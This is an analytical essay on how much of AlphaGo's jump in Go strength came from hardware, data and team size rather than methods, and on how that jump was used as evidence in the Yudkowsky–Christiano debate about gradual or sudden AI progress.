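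The 49% is the share of variance in playing strength that computing power explains statistically, which can differ from the share of progress that hardware caused. If computing power grew tenfold over some period and added 100 points to every program, while better methods added another 150, the line would show 250 points per tenfold increase. Computing power would then seem to explain nearly all the variance, although it caused only 40% of the improvement. Errors in the data lower the explained share, as when ratings based on a few handicap games scatter the data points around the line.

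Thompson and colleagues give two arguments that computing power caused the improvement. Engineers have run experiments in which more computing power improved the results, and organisations would hardly have spent so much on hardware if it didn't help. These arguments show that hardware helps, but not by how much. The experiments on Go programs changed only the hardware, while the points on this line differ in both hardware and program. The gain per doubling of computing power also ranged from almost nothing before 2006 to 200 points for ELF OpenGo.

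A further check uses changes from one data point to the next, so that two quantities don't appear related merely because both rose over the same decades. The slope hardly falls, to 209 points, and computing power explains 24% of the variance in the changes. But the check can't separate the effects of a new method and a bigger machine when both arrive in the same program, as they did in MoGo and AlphaGo. Thompson and colleagues attribute the 2008 peak in spending on Go hardware mainly to the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search, which would mean that the better method was itself a reason to buy bigger machines.

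AlphaGo Zero fits the line especially badly. The line predicts a rating of 2,977 for a machine that performs a million billion operations a second, which is more than AlphaGo Zero's four TPUs could perform. AlphaGo Zero's rating in the paper is 5,135.

The paper's figures for the growth of computing power are also inconsistent. One passage says that the computing power Go programs used has grown about a hundred-billion-fold since 1990, doubling every year. But at that rate, such growth would take more than 36 years, and the paper appeared in 2022. Another passage gives 390-million-fold, which would take just under 30 years at the fitted rate of 95% a year, so the smaller figure is probably right. The paper also reports that the cost of computing for Go fell by 117% a year, which is impossible because a price can't fall by more than 100%.

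Faster processors alone cannot explain even the smaller figure. Doubling every two years for 29 years gives a factor of about 23,000. The remaining factor of 17,000 must have come from larger machines and from chips such as GPUs, which programmers adopted once they had methods that could use them.

The comparison with Deep Blue is also doubtful. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. They add 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs, count each chip as 16 processors, and multiply by 100 for twenty years of improvement in chips. But the CPU and GPU counts come from the largest version in DeepMind's hardware test, and AlphaGo Lee used TPUs instead of GPUs, so including the GPUs overstates the total. Counting a GPU or TPU as only 16 processors understates it. They mention that a single TPU has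 about 65,000 multiplying units.

### Brundage's case for hardware, data and effort

Ten days before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argued that people should be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo's jump than they were. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) mainly objects that comparing distributed AlphaGo with Crazy Stone means comparing the best that a large team of leading researchers could do on a huge cluster with the best that a small team could do on a small machine. The trend among small teams was never a good way to predict what a company could do by putting far more hardware, data and effort into the problem.

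The hardware test was central to Brundage's argument that with one GPU AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than Zen19X. The comparison with Zen19X is probably right. Zen19X was about two ranks above the Zen in DeepMind's tournament, which puts it at roughly 2,350 points, compared with 2,181 for AlphaGo on one GPU. But the one-GPU version had a bottleneck, and a second GPU would have put AlphaGo almost 400 points ahead of Zen19X.

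Brundage thought the best comparison would be between AlphaGo and Darkforest on equal hardware, but did not know of any such test. Darkforest's results on 44 GPUs come close to one, and they suggest that AlphaGo's advantage came mainly from its methods. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which each ran on four TPUs, were also more than a thousand rating points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had used 48. DeepMind could not have made those gains on less hardware if most of AlphaGo's strength had come from the size of the cluster.

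Brundage wrote that nobody could have built a superhuman program with AlphaGo's methods 10 or 20 years earlier. Computers of 1995 were roughly a thousand times slower. A position that AlphaGo's policy network processed in 4.8 milliseconds would have taken about five seconds, and the month of training on 50 processors would have taken some 80 years. AlphaGo's methods therefore needed modern computing power, but computing power does not explain most of AlphaGo's lead over programs of the same year.

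A comparison that excludes hardware gains from the jump should also exclude them from the earlier progress. Grace attributes about half of that progress to faster computers. Doubling computing power every two years, at 100 points per doubling, gives 50 points a year, about half of what one stone a year was worth near 1 dan. On this estimate, better methods alone had added between a third and half a stone a year. Of distributed AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead, about 250 points came from the extra machines and 60 from having more CPUs than Crazy Stone. The remaining 900 points, or 3.9 stones, would represent 8 to 12 years of earlier progress in methods, more than the five to eight years for the whole jump.

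With the one-GPU machine as the baseline, only 1.1 stones of the jump remain, or two to three years of progress. The half that Grace attributes to hardware is also uncertain, because faster computers contributed little just before 2006. But correcting for hardware makes the jump look smaller only if hardware contributed a larger share of the jump than of earlier progress.

### Computing power used in training

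The three stages of AlphaGo's training took 1,450 GPU-days in all, far more than earlier Go programs had used.

| Program | Training | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone's patterns, 2007 | About an hour, no GPU | 0 |
| Clark and Storkey's network, 2014 | 4 days on 1 GPU | 4 |
| Darkforest, 2015 | About 2 weeks on 4 GPUs | 56 |
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 29 days on 50 GPUs | 1,450 |
| ELF OpenGo, 2018 | About 2 weeks on 2,000 GPUs | 27,000 |
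| KataGo, 2019 | 19 days on about 27 GPUs | 510 |

GPUs also became several times faster over these years, so a count of operations is a better measure. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* uses the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations per second for a day. It gives no figure for the AlphaGo of 2015, but its two methods can be applied to the details Silver and colleagues published.

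One method multiplies the GPU-days by the chip's top speed and assumes that the chip is busy a third of the time. OpenAI puts the GPUs in large projects of 2014 to 2016 at 5 to 10 trillion operations a second. At the lower speed, AlphaGo's training took

1,450 × 0.005 × 0.33 = 2.4 petaflop/s-days

and at the higher speed 4.8.

The other method counts the arithmetic in the network. AlphaGo's policy network needs about 2.8 billion operations to process a position, and learning from the position takes three times as many. DeepMind trained it for 340 million steps of 16 positions each, which comes to about 0.5 petaflop/s-days. The value network adds roughly 0.2, and playing the 30 million games it learned from adds another 0.2 if a game lasts about 250 moves. With the day of self-play, the total is about 1. Together, the two methods suggest 1 to 5 petaflop/s-days for the final program. Failed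 experiments and repeated stages would add to this, and DeepMind ran the self-play stage at least twice.

OpenAI estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that trained for less than a week on two GPUs. That is about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, though the figure could be off by a factor of two or three, and it is roughly 350 to 1,700 times as much as AlphaGo Fan used. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* puts the probable cost at about $10 million. That looks high, because OpenAI estimates that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy, and the hardware could be reused.

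DeepMind had moved most of AlphaGo Zero's computing from the games to the training, so its success on four TPUs does not show that it needed little computing power. KataGo is better evidence that methods mattered, because it matched ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the training computation.

The extra training improved AlphaGo Fan mainly through the value network. The policy network alone took 1,050 GPU-days, almost 19 times as many as Darkforest's, but it predicted expert moves no better. The value network added 474 points to single-machine AlphaGo, and a small team could hardly have produced the 30 million self-play games it required.

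### Data and staff

Human game records gave DeepMind little advantage over its rivals. Its policy network learned from KGS games, 35% of them with handicaps, and its playout model learned from 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. Brundage suspected that the KGS records had helped AlphaGo a good deal, and wrote that learning from self-play alone would be more impressive. The records surely saved training time. But Maddison and colleagues had used nearly as many KGS positions in 2014, Clark and Storkey had used about half as many, and neither group's network came close to AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero later used no human games. DeepMind's main advantage in data was its self-play games, which it could produce only with its computing power and a good enough policy network.

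Brundage put the team at 15 to 20 people. The lower number comes from a remark by Silver in a DeepMind video and the higher one from the paper's author list. According to the paper, eight people designed the search, twelve worked on the networks and four built the testing system, with several people in more than one group. Crazy Stone had one programmer and Zen had two.

Several of DeepMind's researchers were also experts on Go programs, and Brundage doubted that AlphaGo's methods were as general as DeepMind suggested. To test how much the hand-designed inputs mattered, Silver and colleagues trained a policy network that saw only the colours of the stones, their liberties and how long ago each was played, using 20 of the 48 numbers per point. With this network, AlphaGo's search won 40% of games against the match version, a loss of about 70 Elo points. With a network that saw only the colours,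 it won 15%, a loss of 300. Most of the Go-specific inputs, such as the results of reading ladders, were therefore together worth less than a third of a stone. The test does not measure what the team's expertise contributed to the design of the search and the training.

Nobody can tell how many Elo points the size of DeepMind's team added, because no small team tried the same approach with the same hardware at the same time. David Wu's work on KataGo showed that a large team was no longer necessary once DeepMind had published its methods. Before that, more people could try more ideas at once, and the hardware let them find out quickly which ones worked. Zen's developers usually needed months to confirm an improvement. Detecting a gain of 10 Elo points takes 4,600 games, which DeepMind could have played in about 31 hours with 400 GPUs.

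## What the jump was taken to show about sudden progress in AI

AlphaGo soon became evidence in an older dispute about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had debated whether a single small project could improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, a scenario Yudkowsky calls "foom". When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Yudkowsky called it a warning sign and said it came at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go.

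He took that figure from DeepMind's paper, where the decade was how long observers had expected to wait rather than an extrapolation of earlier progress. AlphaGo was two or three years ahead of the trend in stones. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still puts the achievement a decade ahead of what many experts thought possible, which also compares it with forecasts.

### Yudkowsky: old ingredients, new strength

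Hanson had argued that an AI's basic design matters less than accumulated knowledge and the specialised parts that many companies build. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, replied that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. A single lab had built it, with a simple design and no market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them, without any program redesigning itself. Most of Yudkowsky's case for foom had relied on AI improving itself, but he now thought very fast progress was possible without that.

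DeepMind's lead did not last long. Yudkowsky had suggested that only Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise could stop others from building an AlphaGo Zero, but Facebook and then KataGo's developer had comparable programs within about two years, using methods DeepMind published. A more secretive lab might have stayed ahead longer.

Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression or a good method for sorting lists, which also outperform people at many specific tasks. But most software combines many such tools, and managing the combination is the hard part, so he doubted that one more tool was much evidence that a few simple ones would be enough to run an economy.

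Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to Go in a written chat about *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that affects the world nearly as much. He therefore predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year.

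Yudkowsky objected that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95% of the ability, and gave AlphaGo as one example. He wrote that it added very little to existing AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Its technical precursors are easy to list, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go strength.

DeepMind's own tests support this only in part, since versions of AlphaGo with two of its three main components were stronger than the old programs but weaker than the full version. Darkforest, developed outside DeepMind, supports it better, because its policy network was as accurate as AlphaGo's but it ranked no higher than the programs of 2012.

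Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much of the technology an earlier system would contain. His claim was about what earlier systems could do. If some AI could foom in a day, he expected that one able to foom in a month would have existed years earlier. So Yudkowsky could be right about AlphaGo's ingredients without refuting that claim.

### Christiano: a neglected game

Christiano said in that chat that he did not know the history of Go programs in much detail. He guessed that a graph of Elo ratings against time or research spending would show nothing very surprising. He thought a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a large lab takes over a problem where an individual programmer had set the previous record, and that it was worth only "a few years".

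About a week later, in a discussion of the numbers with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that programs could improve so much because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". Using Grace's rate of one stone a year, he reasoned that programs had been at 4 or 5 dan in 2012 and that AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger about four years later. He attributed one of those stones to more hardware. He concluded that overtaking the best humans was "not a big discontinuity".

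He thought AlphaGo Zero was a better measure, because AlphaGo had still been improving quickly when it played its famous matches. He first put it five or six years ahead of schedule, then recalculated in Elo points. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, and he took the earlier rate to be 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule in 2017

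Christiano subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more for inflated ratings, which gave seven to nine years. His final guess was about ten, and he conceded that this was "a lot bigger than 5". It is also much more than the two or three years for AlphaGo Fan, mainly because AlphaGo Zero came two years later and was about 2,000 Elo points stronger. Much of that extra gap was measured from games between versions of AlphaGo, and both men had agreed in the first chat that Elo ratings are unreliable so far above human level.

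Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they made the jump look predictable. Christiano answered that he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the value of one stone among amateur dan players, and that the graph he had used dated from before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the definition but felt that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years was a huge leap. On Wedd's scale, however, those ranks are four stones apart, which matches a gain of one stone a year.

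Yudkowsky's doubt about the 5-dan ranks was better supported, because programs did best in very fast games. However, Zen had also held 5 dan in slower games. A stronger objection to Christiano's account of AlphaGo Fan is that progress had nearly stopped after 2012.

### AI Impacts: one case against many

AI Impacts approached the dispute by asking how often technologies of any kind make sudden jumps. It reports that 20 of the 38 trends it examined contained a jump worth at least ten years of earlier progress. However, the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and some covered centuries. Only 1.4% of new data points were clear breaks worth a century or more of earlier progress. The frequency of jumps also depended on the type of measure.

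| Type of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A product feature is desirable but far from the product's whole purpose. Playing strength is nearly the whole purpose of a Go program, so Go fits best with the six performance trends, where jumps were rarer. Six trends are too few to give a reliable rate of jumps.

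AI Impacts discusses AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor that learned several games, but not AlphaGo's strength at Go. Some people had told the group that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in how well one system could play many games. The group replied that people may not have put much effort into that measure before, and added, "We have not investigated this." It also argued that even if the claim were true, one jump among many areas of AI would not raise the expected number of jumps much or show where to expect the next one.

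How much one case matters depends on which cases it is compared with. Adding Go to the 38 trends as another ten-year jump would raise the share with such jumps from 53% to 54%. But only two of the group's completed case studies concern AI (chess programs and image recognition), and neither contained a jump of that size, so adding Go would raise the share among AI cases from zero to one in three. The image-recognition result is weak because it compares the 2012 network AlexNet with just two earlier years of competition data.

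The group said it would expect more jumps in AI if the field had recently seen at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, on a measure that had already attracted some effort. AlphaGo Fan falls short of ten years on the long trend, though AlphaGo Zero just reaches it by Christiano's final guess.

### Had Go attracted serious effort?

Computer Go met AI Impacts' standard of "some prior effort", given the decades of work on Go programs and the prizes on offer. Christiano had a much higher standard in mind. He expected spending on the most important AI technologies to grow until the supply of skilled people was the main limit. Computer Go was far from that point, since one or two people wrote the leading programs.

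Christiano pointed out that chess had received much more development effort than Go. Chess ratings show no jump equal to ten years of progress, which fits his explanation, though chess positions are also easier for a program to evaluate. He thought the ratings needed at least one more data point, from after programmers had refined their neural networks, to show the networks' full effect. Yudkowsky would have expected chess progress to speed up for Deep Blue, level off and then jump with DeepMind's programs, but he did not hold this view strongly.

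Low investment explains why so much improvement was available in Go. This explanation supports expecting gradual progress elsewhere only if investors fund the right technology in time. Yudkowsky argued that the decisive system might come from an unusual part of a rich industry, where somebody spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Christiano expected it to be an ordinary example of technology that was already earning a lot of money. The history of Go can't settle their disagreement, because computer Go never became a rich industry.

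### Was progress inside DeepMind gradual?

The public saw no program between Zen and AlphaGo Fan, but DeepMind's staff may have seen several. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of research notes, raises the question of how many designs DeepMind tried and how strong the second-best one was. If DeepMind discarded many designs, its internal progress was probably smoother than the public record shows.

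DeepMind has not published such a history, but its version numbers allow a rough estimate. Version 13 of AlphaGo played Fan Hui, and version 18 played Lee Sedol. The 595-point gain over those five steps averages about 120 points, or half a stone, per version. The strengths of the first twelve versions are unknown.

In DeepMind's tests of separate components, a single change, such as adding the value network or merging the two networks in AlphaGo Zero, could add two or three stones of strength, but no single change accounts for the whole improvement from Zen to AlphaGo Zero. These tests used finished programs, however, and the steps during development may have been larger or smaller because of the order in which DeepMind added the parts.

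On this evidence, progress inside DeepMind was probably very fast but came in several steps. That would fit what Christiano said of another AI product, that its usefulness grows smoothly and the size of the visible steps depends on decisions about when to release it. These steps would not have helped DeepMind's rivals, who learned of AlphaGo more than three months after it had beaten Fan Hui. According to Issawiki, Hanson would not care much either way, because he regards Go as a narrow technology.

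### How sudden it looked to Go players

*The Story of AlphaGo*, published by the Go teaching site Go Magic, describes steady, unspectacular progress until 2015, when "the story bent sharply". More recently, other people who know the game have disputed popular accounts that skip from HandTalk's wins over children in 1997 to the defeat of Lee Sedol. One objection is that these accounts leave out 2011 to 2015, when programs already played like strong amateurs. By 2011, Zen was stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists, and some of them trained against it. By 2014, it may have been useful even to people preparing to become professionals.

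The same critic considers "instantly" an exaggeration at professional level too. Lee believed that he could have beaten the AlphaGo of October 2015, and he won a game the following March. His belief is consistent with the ratings, since AlphaGo Fan was rated only about one amateur rank above Fan Hui, and the best professionals were above him by more than that.

How sudden the change looked depended on the player's rank. A 5-kyu amateur saw programs catch up in the 2000s and pull ahead over several years. A top professional could still give the best public programs a handicap of three or four stones in 2015, but within a year or so had no chance against AlphaGo Master.

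### From a board game to economically important work

The AI researchers interviewed in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn 2016) were mostly interested in whether AlphaGo's methods would work elsewhere. Francesca Rossi of IBM thought they seemed general enough to apply beyond games. Bart Selman called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and a search algorithm, and saw great potential in combining the two. But useful methods can spread to other fields without causing a jump in every one. Stuart Russell was more cautious about the result itself, because the world's best players were considerably stronger than Fan Hui.

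Go was unusually favourable to fast learning because its rules are exact, a program can play millions of games against itself, and each game ends with a clear result. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but replied that people had still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. If people predicted slow progress elsewhere because they thought the real world was much harder to learn from, he wanted them to state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

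Christiano thought that large jumps become much rarer as a technology grows more important and more people work on it. He argued that new inventions usually start out too weak to matter much, and that by the time they do matter, an industry is improving them in small steps. Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons as a counterexample. Data from AI Impacts partly support both views. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy released per weight of explosive equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the group found, on weak evidence, no clear gain in cost-effectiveness.

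Yudkowsky named AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a second case in which the company had shocked a field by combining existing ideas. Predicting protein shapes is closer to useful work than playing Go is. Christiano did not know how much effort others had put into the problem, and guessed that the program's economic value was fairly small. A jump would surprise him only if it was worth far more than the research had cost.

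Yudkowsky and Christiano then looked for a bet they would disagree on, and considered Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model. Christiano expected its value to start below ten million dollars a year and then perhaps double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two. Christiano complained that someone who makes no prediction in advance should not later claim that events proved him right. The complaint partly applies to AlphaGo too, since Yudkowsky had written in 2017 that he would not have predicted it and would have lost money betting against such fast progress.
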